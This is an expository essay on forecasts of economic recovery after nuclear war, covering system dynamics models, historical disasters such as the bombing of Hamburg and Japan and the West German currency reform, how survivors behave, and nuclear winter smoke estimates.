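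An attack could leave a firm with too much debt to borrow for rebuilding. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and debts of $40 million. Its owners' share is $60 million, so it owes 67 cents for each dollar of that share. If an attack destroys half the assets, the owners' share falls to $10 million and the firm owes $4 for each dollar. A lender applying peacetime rules would refuse it a loan when it needed to rebuild. If the government also halved the debt, the firm would again owe 67 cents for each dollar. In 1981 Peterson and colleagues published a separate model of natural resource industries, in which a shortage of cash for rebuilding was the most common obstacle to recovery.

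At Pacific Northwest Laboratories, Belzer and Roop (1984) updated the 1980 model, revised its rules for investment and added a banking system. They simulated balanced attacks of 10, 30 and 50 per cent and assumed that foreign trade stopped for six years. In the simulations of the two larger attacks, people lost confidence and left their jobs or worked less, which reduced output and lowered confidence further. When they removed these psychological effects from the 30 per cent case, the economy performed much better.

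Belzer and Roop also modelled six years of looser monetary policy, with an inflation target of 20 per cent instead of 3. The economy grew faster, but prices rose more. After an unbalanced attack that hit energy and transport hardest, policies aimed directly at the shortages were highly effective. They thought direct rationing might be unavoidable after a major attack.

### Collapse after a small attack

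Sastry and colleagues used a corrected version of the 1980 model and made further changes, mainly to fuel and imports. They first simulated a balanced attack that killed 40 per cent of the population and destroyed 40 per cent of the capital. Even with no psychological effects, GNP took about 25 years to return to its prewar level, growing by an average of about 2 per cent a year. This recovery was much slower than in Dresch and Baum's model.

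They then simulated three attacks chosen to do more damage to essential industries. They adapted the largest, the "60/40" attack, from Arthur Katz's book *Life After Nuclear War*, replacing his one-megaton weapons with 550-kiloton ones. The counter-energy attack aimed 239 weapons at refineries, fuel reserves, pipeline junctions and every commercial port. The third attack added 92 weapons against industries such as steel, engines and semiconductors. The table gives each attack's size in equivalent megatons, a unit based on the area that blast damages.

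| | 60/40 | Counter-energy | Counter-energy and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Soviet arsenal | 6.5 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Killed or injured at once | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Industry destroyed | 40 per cent | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| GNP without psychological effects | Collapses within a few years | Stays below a third of its prewar level | Similar, but less stable at first |
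| GNP with mild psychological effects | Collapses sooner | About a quarter of its prewar level for 20 years | About a fifth for 25 years |

Sastry and colleagues concluded that an attack with 1 to 2 per cent of the Soviet arsenal could cause a complete and lasting economic crash. The lower figure comes from measuring the counter-energy attack by its total yield. They put that yield at 1 per cent of the arsenal's or less, but the weapons they list add up to about 78 megatons, or 1.3 per cent of the 6,000 megatons they assumed for the arsenal.

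The word "crash" also covers two different results. In the standard run of the counter-energy attack, GNP stagnated at a low level. The economy collapsed fully only when Sastry and colleagues added psychological effects. The "moderate" setting caused collapse within three years. With the "mild" setting and a slower return of transport, which they considered the most realistic combination, collapse came in the second decade. By collapse they meant that the country no longer worked as one integrated economy, so regional or local production could continue.

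In the model, the loss of transport caused most of the damage. Without fuel, 95 per cent of the country's transport equipment became unusable. GNP fell by more than half in the first year, although 92 per cent of manufacturing capacity was still standing. The weapons killed about 8 per cent of the population directly, but almost 60 per cent had died within two years, mostly because food from the farms could not reach the coastal cities.

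The ten-missile case in the 1979 congressional study had a different outcome because that attack left more than a third of refining capacity, enough for rationing to protect the food supply. The counter-energy attack left less than 5 per cent, and farming alone could have used nearly all of that.

In *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain*, Blouin and colleagues recently applied system dynamics to a similar problem, using the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela as a case study. They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt the food supply, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. Famine could be widespread if a high-altitude nuclear explosion disabled the grid and recovery took a year. This supports the view that how long an interruption lasts can determine how many people starve, even where farms and factories survive.

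### How much depended on confidence

Sastry and colleagues left psychological effects out of their standard runs because they could not measure them reliably, but they published the numbers they used in the two settings they tested.

| As a share of the normal level | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when living standards are half what people want | 80 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Confidence when GNP is falling by 50 per cent a year | 90 per cent | 40 per cent |
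| Productivity when confidence is a quarter of normal | 60 per cent | 45 per cent |
| People willing to work when confidence is a quarter of normal | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |

If the first two conditions both hold and their effects multiply, confidence falls to 72 per cent of normal on the mild setting, and productivity falls by only about a tenth. On the moderate setting, confidence falls to 20 per cent of normal. Half the workforce may then leave and the rest may work at 45 per cent of their usual productivity, so the country could have less than a quarter of its normal labour. After the balanced 40 per cent attack, the economy returned to near its standard path within a few years on the mild setting, but collapsed within five years on the moderate one.

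Nobody had good evidence for choosing between them. Peterson and colleagues based their threshold on qualitative information and admitted that it was hard to estimate precisely. Thompson (1986) pointed out in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster* that no disaster in recorded history resembles a major nuclear war, so studies of past disasters can only suggest how survivors might behave. The 1979 congressional study at the Atomic Archive listed a long economic spiral and political disintegration among effects whose likelihood was "as incalculable as their magnitude". That probably described what anyone knew more accurately than a threshold of 25 to 50 per cent did.

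In Belzer and Roop's simulations, the economy began to spiral somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent destruction. This overlaps with the earlier range but does not independently confirm the threshold, because they used a revised version of the same model. Sastry and colleagues also used that model. Only Hill and Gardiner built a separate one, and they did not try to estimate a threshold.

Comparing the models with past data could not show whether they were right about recovery from nuclear war either. Peterson and colleagues checked their 1980 model against data from 1965 to 1977 and found that its results were generally within 20 per cent of the real figures, which was their goal. This shows that the model could roughly reproduce a growing economy. But GNP never came close to halving in those years, so the data could not test the model's assumptions about how people would behave if it did.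 System dynamics modellers also rely heavily on interviews with managers and foremen, who can explain how a factory responds when orders fall but had never run one after a nuclear attack.

### Whether rigid rules caused the collapse

People in the models often kept following peacetime rules that they might soon have abandoned. The stagnation after 50 per cent destruction disappeared when Peterson and colleagues let firms borrow more, and the decline caused by debt disappeared when the government reduced what firms owed. Governments have changed such rules before, as West Germany did in its currency reform of 1948. But someone must have the authority to write off debts, and people must believe the new rules will last. The results are therefore best read as a warning of what would happen if a government failed to act.

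Sastry and colleagues also simulated the balanced attack with half as many deaths and more injuries. GNP was about a third lower in the first year because the injured needed food and care but could not work. The medical sector ordered more buildings and equipment, but many patients had died by the time these were ready, which left it with too much capacity for more than fifteen years. The early burden is plausible, but such a long surplus is harder to believe because a government short of buildings would probably put empty hospitals to other uses.

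The model could also be very sensitive to small changes. In one test of the balanced attack, imports stopped completely and took five years to return to normal, which made little difference to the recovery. When they took ten years, the economy collapsed. Sastry and colleagues inferred that the country needed a minimum level of imports. That may be right, but the collapse could also have come from a rule in the model that no longer makes sense so far from normal conditions.

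These objections apply less to the transport results, because those do not require any loss of confidence. But the results depend on how quickly transport returns, which Sastry and colleagues had to assume. They spread the return over about three years, which is more believable than Dresch and Baum's assumption that all the refineries came back at once. In tests on the balanced attack, GNP remained at about a quarter of its prewar level when transport held back the economy for a year to a year and a half, and at about a tenth when it did so for three years. Even a delay of a few months left GNP lower than in the balanced attack alone.

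The model also didn't allow people to move to where the food was. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that survivors might migrate to the Midwest and farm by hand, which would avoid mass starvation. GNP would then be lower than in the simulation and might take several decades to recover, but far more people would be alive.

Using total GNP instead of GNP per head also makes the standard run look worse for the survivors than it was. If GNP was just under a third of its prewar level and a little over 40 per cent of the population was still alive, GNP per head could have been more than three-quarters of its prewar level. Sastry and colleagues rejected GNP per head as a measure because a much smaller country would no longer have the same economy. That choice is reasonable but hard to reconcile with their statement that survivors might live at near-medieval levels for decades. The main loss in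 this run was the death of more than half the population.

Other assumptions made the forecasts too optimistic. Sastry and colleagues assumed that banks, financial records and communications would keep working, that decision-makers would know at once what had survived, and that restoring transport would take no investment away from other industries. They knew that some experts expected the banking system to fail, including Yves Laulan, who wrote in 1982 of a return to barter. Belzer and Roop modeled a banking system that could change interest rates and the supply of credit, but they also assumed that it would keep working. None of these models appears to have simulated what would happen if people refused to accept money, so they included only part of what institutions contribute to recovery.

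It is therefore hard to say whether the models were too pessimistic overall. They gave good reasons to doubt forecasts of recovery within ten years, since they could produce either growth or decline. They were much less reliable for predicting how large a share of its people and industry an economy could lose before it collapsed.

The modellers drew opposite lessons for policy. Peterson and colleagues wanted extensive civil defence, including stockpiles of equipment and technical knowledge. Pugh-Roberts Associates advised planners to aim for balance among sectors rather than maximum survival. Sastry and colleagues thought civil defence would make little difference, because an attacker could add weapons or aim at fuel and ports. They argued that each superpower could cut its arsenal by more than 95 per cent and still deter the other. Their position, like that of Peterson and colleagues, depends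 on the economy being fragile, but Peterson and colleagues thought preparation could change that.

Later analysts often returned to general equilibrium models, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand. This is one of the assumptions that system dynamics modellers had tried to avoid. FEMA was using its Dynamic General Equilibrium Model for a variety of emergency problems when NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated it in 1988. *End time economics*, a recent survey of research on catastrophes, identifies only one study that tries to model how a nuclear war would affect the global economy. That study, by Hochman and colleagues (2022), also uses a general equilibrium model, one that economists had originally developed to study climate change.

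## Evidence from bombed cities and past disasters

The simulations could show how an economy might recover or collapse, but not what real survivors would do, so analysts turned to earlier disasters. In April 1963, RAND published a historical survey of such cases that Jack Hirshleifer had written for the Air Force. Two years later, he argued that history gave no grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery.

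### Hirshleifer's cases

Hirshleifer's *Economic Behaviour in Adversity* (1987) collected his studies of the Black Death, the Russian Civil War and the bombing of Germany and Japan. According to the Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), he concluded that the historical record did not support the popular picture of survivors returning to savagery. He accepted that nobody could prove society would never break down.

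In an article for the online economics library Econlib, Hirshleifer distinguished community-wide disasters from society-wide ones. A flood or a bombing raid damages one community, and the surrounding society provides a safety net. A famine, a revolution or defeat in total war threatens that safety net.

His main example of a community-wide disaster was Hamburg. Fire-bomb raids in July and August 1943 destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 per cent of those at risk. About half the survivors left. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its former productivity.

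Russia suffered a society-wide disaster between 1917 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized farmers' surplus crops, conscripted labour and tried to do without markets. By 1920 industrial output was 20.4 per cent of its 1913 level, and more than half the people of Moscow and Petrograd had gone. In 1921 the government replaced the seizures with a proportional tax and made private trade legal again. The Fraser Institute reports that industrial output had risen by 75 per cent by 1923.

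That rise still left industry at only about 36 per cent of its 1913 level. The civil war had also largely ended, so the new policy was not the only change. At its peak, American relief during the famine of 1921–22 fed around ten million people.

Hirshleifer thought that in a society-wide disaster, the trade of food for manufactured goods between country and city failed first. The trouble usually starts with a real shortage, which may come from war or a transport breakdown. The government then caps food prices to keep shares fair or prevent unrest, so farmers send less to the cities. Townspeople turn to barter and the black market, or leave. Factories produce less, and if the government seizes crops by force, farmers may stop growing them. Hirshleifer wrote that governments had historically given way by that point.

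The Black Death, which Hirshleifer (1966) examined in *Disaster and Recovery*, comes closest to nuclear war in the share of people it killed. About 40 per cent of Europe's population died between 1347 and 1352. But the plague left buildings, tools and land intact, so each survivor had more to work with, whereas a nuclear attack would also destroy capital. *Pandemics and cities*, a recent study of plague deaths in individual cities, found that cities took up to two centuries on average to regain their former populations, and that some did much better than others.

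Hirshleifer's conclusion was about *ultimate* recovery, whether it took a few months, as in Hamburg, or two centuries, as in the plague cities. It is therefore little help in judging Winter's question of whether recovery would come before the food stocks ran out.

### Bombed places compared with places that escaped

Economists have since tested how lasting such damage is by comparing places that suffered more with places that suffered less. In the best-known work, Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of Japan. They first compared the populations of 303 Japanese cities before and after the war. Bombing had destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 targeted cities. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the population loss that bombing caused, then measured how much of it each city regained. The typical city had returned to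 its former share of Japan's population within 15 years. When they also allowed for each city's prewar growth rate, they found that the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) then examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities to see whether a large enough shock could permanently change a city's pattern of industry. They found no sign that one had.

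Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland reached a similar result for Vietnam in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011). They compared 584 districts using American military records of the bombs dropped on each. Heavily bombed districts might have differed from the others before the war, so they also predicted how heavily each district was bombed from its distance to the border between North and South, since the bombing was heaviest near there. They found no lasting harm to consumption, poverty, literacy, infrastructure or population density by 2002.

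Laos recovered less well. In *Collateral Damage*, Juan Felipe Riaño and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that its bombed areas were still poorer almost 50 years after the war. An increase of one standard deviation in the weight of bombs was associated with a 9.3 per cent lower GDP per head. This was partly due to unexploded bombs, which remained dangerous long after the attacks had stopped.

All these studies compare places within one country, so they can't detect a loss that every place suffers, which is a serious limitation when applying them to nuclear war. If a war halved the population of every Japanese city, no city's share of the total would change, and the method would show no damage. Davis and Weinstein showed that bombed cities caught up with the rest of Japan, but not how Japan would have recovered if the whole country had been devastated.

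Most residents of the cities in their study had also survived. Deaths averaged about 1 per cent of the population in the 144 cities with recorded casualties. Much of the later growth could have come from refugees going home.

Studies of natural disasters avoid the first problem by comparing whole countries. *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2013), by Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues, compared each country hit by a disaster with a weighted average of similar countries that had not been hit. Only extremely large disasters reduced output in the long run, and even that effect came from two cases, Iran and Nicaragua, where a revolution followed the disaster. But most natural disasters hit only part of a country, so large local losses may not show up in national figures.

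Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014). They reconstructed every country's exposure to tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008. A cyclone year worse than 90 per cent of the others left income per head 7.4 per cent below its earlier trend two decades later. This loss is easy to miss because countries kept growing after such storms. It is small compared with the losses in a nuclear attack, but it is evidence against the idea that economies naturally return to their old path.

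### Help from outside the damage

People most often cite Hiroshima as proof that a city can recover from a nuclear weapon. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) studied the city block by block in *The economic dynamics of city structure*. The bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of the centre. The city government estimates 140,000 people, out of about 350,000, had died by the end of 1945. Within five years the centre was again the main hub of the city's economy.

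Takeda and Yamagishi attribute this mainly to the advantages of being near other people and businesses. Their model reproduces the recovery only if it includes those advantages. But the model has a second solution, in which the centre stays empty because nobody expects anyone else to return. They suggest that government plans, property rights and the surviving pattern of tram lines may have led people to expect a recovery, and so helped to bring it about. The second solution is hard to reconcile with Davis and Weinstein's finding that Japanese cities had only one stable pattern. Takeda and Yamagishi answer that people tend to expect a return to normal after wartime destruction, so centres rarely stay empty. Survivors of an attack on a hundred cities at once would have less reason to expect a return to normal.

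The area around Hiroshima also still functioned. Many buildings on the outskirts survived, and some outer districts gained population as people moved there from the centre. Japan as a whole lost about 4 per cent of its prewar population, according to *The Demographic Impact of World War II on Japan* (2015). Hiroshima lost about 40 per cent. In the heavier attack that Goen and colleagues studied, the United States would lose 39 per cent of its population, roughly the same share as Hiroshima, but without a less damaged country around it.

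The damaged place usually had three advantages: supplies from outside, a working state, and an end to the attacks. The attacks on Hamburg continued, but the city could still draw on the rest of Germany. Because these advantages usually occurred together, almost none of the evidence can show how much each contributed to recovery, or what would have happened without any of them.

Davis and Weinstein found that government money for rebuilding particular Japanese cities explained little of their growth. It accounted for less than one percentage point in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960. But their measure left out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies, because the government did not distribute these according to where the damage was. This kind of help kept people in the cities alive long enough to rebuild, so the finding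 does not settle how much recovery depended on aid.

Hirshleifer had seen the difficulty long before his historical survey. In *Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (Hirshleifer, 1955), he imagined hydrogen bombs on the hundred largest American cities, which held 29 per cent of the population and whose metropolitan areas held 51 per cent. He wrote that a national economy could support a few ruined cities, as in the Second World War, but that there was "serious doubt" that it could support a hundred. He added that if an enemy could deliver thousands of such bombs, so few people might survive without radical preparations that analysing the aftermath would have little point.

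Participants in *Problems of Post-Attack Recovery*, a session at a conference on the effects of a general war, also asked what would have happened to the bombed nations if no help had arrived, particularly in the first winter. Ayres guessed that Europe and Japan might have needed ten years to recover. He also pointed out that Germany had recovered after the First World War despite a blockade, although that war had done little physical damage to it. No participant could name a country that had lost its cities and then rebuilt them without outside help.

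### West Germany after 1945

West Germany is the closest case of a whole country repairing its institutions after heavy destruction. Hill used it as the model for discussing money, taxes and compensation after a nuclear attack, though he recognised that no perfect parallel exists.

The Allies kept the Nazi government's price ceilings, dating from a freeze in 1936. The amount of money in circulation had grown more than tenfold since then, so money bought very little at the legal prices. In the American zone, the authorities distributed only 950 calories of food per person per day in July 1945. The ration rose to 1,550 in October 1946 and fell to 1,040 the following April. Huge numbers of people travelled to the countryside to trade clothes and furniture for potatoes.

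On 20 June 1948 the Western Allies replaced the old currency and cut the money supply by 93 per cent. Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy in the American and British zones, removed many price controls at the same time. Goods reappeared in the shops the next day, and short-distance rail travel fell to less than 40 per cent of its earlier volume as people stopped travelling to look for food. Hirshleifer took this as strong evidence that a working currency and price system could restart an economy.

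The controls certainly made the hunger worse, and the Fraser Institute, which favours free markets, largely blames them for it. But Germany had also lost its eastern farmland, its transport was badly damaged, and food was scarce in much of the world. Erhard's reforms left rents, several staple foods and some basic materials under control. Unemployment passed 10 per cent by early 1950.

Historians also disagree about how much the currency reform achieved. Werner Abelshauser argued that recovery was under way by late 1947, once the railways were working better, and that the official figures exaggerate the jump in output in 1948 because firms had been hiding production from the authorities. Albrecht Ritschl re-examined the figures in 1985 and defended the older view that the reform made a large difference. Both could be partly right, since repaired railways would have allowed production to grow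 and sound money would have given firms a reason to sell what they made.

The importance of foreign aid is also disputed. West Germany received about $1.4 billion under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, but most of it came after the currency reform. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that Marshall aid was too small to explain Western Europe's growth through investment alone, and that it mattered more because it encouraged governments to adopt market policies. Their argument concerns growth after 1948, not the food that the United States and Britain had been sending since 1945. Without that food, many more Germans would have starved before the currency reform.

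Despite the destruction of German cities, Abelshauser found that West German industry also had more fixed capital in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the losses from bombing. About eight million refugees and expellees had arrived by 1950, so workers were plentiful. By Winter's threshold, West Germany probably had enough capital to be viable, and its main shortages were of food, transport and usable money. Currency reform alone would not bring recovery to a country that had lost half its factories.

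The reform needed an authority that could impose it. It wiped out most savings but spared people who owned land or factories, and parliament did not pass a general law to share the losses until 1952. In 1955 Hirshleifer called such changes of fortune perhaps the most explosive result of an attack, because people who had lost everything would live beside others who had lost nothing. Germany put off that conflict for four years under Allied occupation, but a country whose government was badly damaged might have no one able to postpone it.

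Cochrane and Mileti (1986), in *The Consequences of Nuclear War*, thought the conditions behind the German and Japanese recoveries were unlikely to recur after a nuclear war. Rapid recovery after past wars had depended on monetary reform and the restoration of property rights, which both require knowing who owned and owed what. By the 1980s, computers held much of that information, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage computers across the whole country.

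### How survivors behave

Forecasts of recovery also depended on assumptions about what survivors would do in the first weeks. Greene and colleagues described two camps. Charles Fritz of the National Academy of Sciences and Peter Nordlie of Human Sciences Research, who had spent years studying disasters, expected survivors to behave in strongly adaptive ways. Robert Lifton, a Yale psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima for his book *Death in Life* (1968), was much more pessimistic. He described a loss of feeling that protected people at first but could last for years.

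The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Nordlie was mainly predicting how people would behave, while Lifton was describing what survivors felt, often many years later. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1968), the proceedings of the 1967 symposium, Nordlie predicted that mass panic would not occur, except perhaps if a large part of a city's population suddenly tried to leave. But he also expected extreme, long-lasting fear, and survivors who were quiet, passive and fairly willing to follow instructions. Lifton's description could fit such people too.

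Several of Nordlie's other predictions were bad news for the economic forecasts, even though they involved no panic or crime:

- People who had to choose between their families and their jobs would generally choose their families.
- In the worst-hit areas, survivors might spend all their time for weeks or months finding food and other necessities.
- After a massive attack, many people would move to less damaged regions, whereas after small disasters helpers usually converge on the damaged area.

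All of this is reasonable behaviour, but it would take workers away from refineries and farms during the months that Winter thought decisive. Nordlie said the most general problem for planners was the gap between what people would want to do and what recovery required. He also warned that disaster studies covered limited areas and never damage to a whole society, a difference he called "crucial".

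In *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure* (1966), Vestermark, Heer and colleagues agreed that panic was highly unlikely. But they questioned how much knowing this would help planners, because the outcome would depend more on institutions than on individual reactions.

Evidence from wartime and later disasters mostly supports Fritz and Nordlie on cooperation. According to Ghamari-Tabrizi, the American survey of bombing in Germany found that civilians' morale fell but they kept working efficiently while they had the means. Hirshleifer found no sign of a serious crime problem in wartime evacuations, although crime was common among displaced people in Germany after the war. New Yorkers mostly helped one another during the 1965 blackout but looted on a large scale during the 1977 one. Hirshleifer thought such exceptions usually had a visible cause, often a strong sense of grievance that predated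 the disaster.

COVID-19 tested cooperation across whole societies and for much longer. The *World Happiness Report* (2022) found that donating, volunteering and helping strangers were about a quarter more common worldwide in 2021 than before the pandemic. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection rates in 177 countries. They estimated that there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13 per cent fewer if every country had had at least its level of trust in government. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries can't establish. Still, the two studies together suggest that willingness to help is common, but that its effect depends on whether people believe others will also do their part.

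The pandemic was still a mild test. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Farms, factories and power stations remained intact. Nobody has observed how long people keep trusting strangers when food is running out everywhere.

The evidence best supports Hirshleifer's optimism about how survivors behave and how cities recover. Most survivors would probably try to cooperate, and a ruined city can revive quickly if the country around it can feed it. The support is much weaker for his broader claim that history gives no reason to doubt a nation's ultimate recovery. Among his historical cases, the nations that recovered quickly had kept most of their people, and the worst-damaged of them had also received food from abroad.

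## Smoke, cooling and famine

Germany could get food from abroad after 1945 because the war had left North America's farms untouched. A large nuclear war might spare no farms, because smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and cool and darken the whole planet for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Nobody had worked this out before 1982, so earlier recovery forecasts didn't include it.

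### What analysts expected before 1982

In 1958 Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote that nobody knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or crops. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) cites his memo and traces the research that followed. Until the mid-1970s, scientists mainly studied fallout, and the dust and nitrogen oxides that the explosions themselves would produce.

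In 1965, Ayres made a detailed estimate of the effects of dust, using volcanoes as a guide. A year after Krakatoa erupted in 1883, instruments in the northern hemisphere recorded 13 per cent less sunlight than usual. Ayres assumed that 10,000 megatons exploding at ground level would lift about a cubic mile of debris into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. If 1 per cent of the debris stayed there for a year as fine dust, sunlight would fall by about 2 per cent.

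He calculated the cooling from the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it radiates. Radiated energy rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a lasting 10 per cent loss of sunlight lowers the temperature by about 2.5 per cent, or 7.5°C. By the same rule, a 2 per cent loss would eventually cool the surface by about 1.5°C.

Ayres calculated that a fall of only 1°C would delay the winter wheat harvest in the Pacific Northwest by about ten days, giving insects, birds and disease more time to damage the crop. He thought a war of more than 10,000 megatons would most likely cause a temporary cold spell of a few degrees, but wrote that a new ice age was "not even inconceivable".

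He came close to discovering the problem of smoke. His report had one chapter on how fires would spread and another on particles in the stratosphere, but he never connected the two. He considered smoke only as chemical pollution, called any further comment "sheer speculation" and suggested more research.

In 1975 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences also examined a 10,000-megaton war. According to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a government booklet that drew on the committee's work, such a war would tear up some 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil if half the weapons exploded at ground level, about twice as much as Krakatoa threw out. No eruption on record had caused a worldwide catastrophe, so dust alone seemed unlikely to cause one. The committee was more worried about ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. It estimated that nitrogen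 oxides from the fireballs could destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere.

By 1979, Greene and colleagues were listing a new ice age among the exaggerated fears about nuclear war. They thought more than enough food would survive and the problem would be distributing it. They also thought farms could soon be highly productive again. They quoted Ayres's conclusion that none of the ecological catastrophes he had examined was plausible, but not his remark about an ice age.

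They expected any cooling to be brief, which was reasonable for coarse dust because it soon falls out of the air, but this reasoning did not cover smoke. They could not have learned about the smoke from burning cities from past nuclear tests, which took place over deserts, oceans and Arctic islands and never set fire to a city. Planners who ignored fire when they estimated deaths also had little reason to ask where its smoke would go.

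### How smoke could ruin harvests

Cities contain a lot of fuel, including timber, plastics, asphalt and oil. When this fuel burns with too little air, some of its carbon becomes soot, also called black carbon. Smoke contains both soot and paler organic particles, so a tonne of smoke contains less than a tonne of soot. Researchers measure both smoke and soot in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes).

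A rough calculation shows how much the soot reaching the upper air depends on the density of fuel on the ground. Wartime Hamburg had 32 pounds of fuel per square foot, or about 156,000 tonnes per square kilometre. If all of it burned, 2 per cent of it became soot and rain soon washed out a fifth of the soot, each square kilometre would add about 2,500 tonnes to the upper air. Fires covering 2,000 square kilometres would then add 5 Tg. Typical American suburbs have 2 pounds of fuel per square foot, so fires there would have to cover 32,000 square kilometres to add the same amount.

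The height the soot reaches matters just as much. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot can stay in the stratosphere for years because there is no rain there. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher. Mineral dust mostly scatters light, so it gets much less of this lift.

Spread evenly around the Earth, 5 Tg of soot comes to about a hundredth of a gram above each square metre. The share of overhead sunlight that gets through is roughly

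e^(−km)

where m is the number of grams of soot above each square metre and k is the area of light that one gram can block. If k is 5 square metres, 5 Tg of soot blocks about 5 per cent of the light and 150 Tg blocks about 77 per cent. Thirty times as much soot therefore blocks only about 16 times as much light, because much of the added soot is in the shadow of other soot.

With less sunlight, the land cools within days or weeks. The oceans cool more slowly but stay cold longer, even after the soot has gone. Less water evaporates from a cold surface, so less rain falls. Crops suffer well before average temperatures reach freezing, because a single summer frost can kill them and they may not have time to ripen in a shorter growing season. Soot also heats the stratosphere and speeds up ozone loss, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground once the air begins to clear.

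### Estimates since 1982

Paul Crutzen and John Birks identified the problem in 1982, while studying the atmospheric effects of nuclear war for the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest and produce 200 to 400 Tg of smoke. The smoke would reduce noon sunlight in summer to between a half and one-150th of its normal strength. They did not calculate how much the surface would cool.

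In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated how much smoke from a nuclear war would cool the land, in a study known by their initials as TTAPS. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons produced 225 Tg of smoke, and inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. An attack on cities with only 100 megatons had almost as severe an effect, because cities hold so much fuel. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and left out winds, seasons and the warming effect of oceans on land.

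Before TTAPS, many people had assumed that countries outside the war would be fairly safe. An article in Scientific American noted that the few authoritative studies of global effects had tended to play them down. TTAPS challenged that assumption, but its numbers were very uncertain. According to *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter in a 1985 National Academies review, the processes were too complex to predict in quantitative detail. The review's main case assumed 180 Tg of smoke, within a plausible range of 20 to 650 Tg.

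In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in which oceans warmed the land and rain removed some of the smoke. They found that summer temperatures over land in the northern middle latitudes would fall by roughly 10 to 15°C, much less than TTAPS had found. In *Foreign Affairs*, they gave the most apocalyptic version of nuclear winter a "vanishingly low level of probability". But that much cooling in July would still destroy most northern crops, so their revision changed the temperature forecast much more than the food forecast.

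SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, assessed the effects of nuclear war, from the explosions themselves to changes in the atmosphere. In a 1985 companion volume on ecology and farming, it concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, including many people in countries that no weapon had hit.

In newer models, the cooling lasts longer. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others simulated the ten years after a war, using a model that included the full stratosphere and a circulating ocean. In the simulations, sunlight lifted the soot so high that much of it remained for several years. With 5 Tg of soot, the world cooled by about 1.25°C on average. With 150 Tg, it cooled by 7 to 8°C and rainfall dropped by about 45 per cent. After a decade, the world was still about 4°C colder than before the war.

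Robock and colleagues report that other modelling groups found similar effects from similar amounts of soot, most recently in a 2026 study of a war in Eastern Europe. Speakers at a meeting described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) said that the cooling in some of the larger scenarios would exceed that of the last ice age. Agreement between models is good evidence of what soot would do once it was in the stratosphere, but not of how much would get there, because the modellers usually choose that amount themselves.

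### How much soot, and how high

The main dispute is over that number. In 2007 Toon and colleagues considered a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. They estimated that such a war could send 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. They inferred the amount of fuel from population density and assumed that rain would remove only a fifth of the soot as it rose.

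Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory re-examined the same war in 2018. They simulated the blast, fire and smoke plume of one weapon in detail and multiplied the result by 100. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but only about 0.2 Tg reached the stratosphere. They concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

The two groups therefore differ by less than a factor of two on how much soot the fires would produce, but by a factor of about 25 on how much of it would affect the climate. Most of the larger gap comes from their different estimates of how high the soot would rise.

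Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos group had modelled the fires on a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less fuel than a crowded South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, when fires might still be burning. Reisner and colleagues ran further cases with more fuel and stood by their conclusion. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, published results that give some support to both sides. They found that soot from fires with little fuel stayed low and soon rained out, while soot from fires with plenty of fuel rose high enough to cool the climate for several years.

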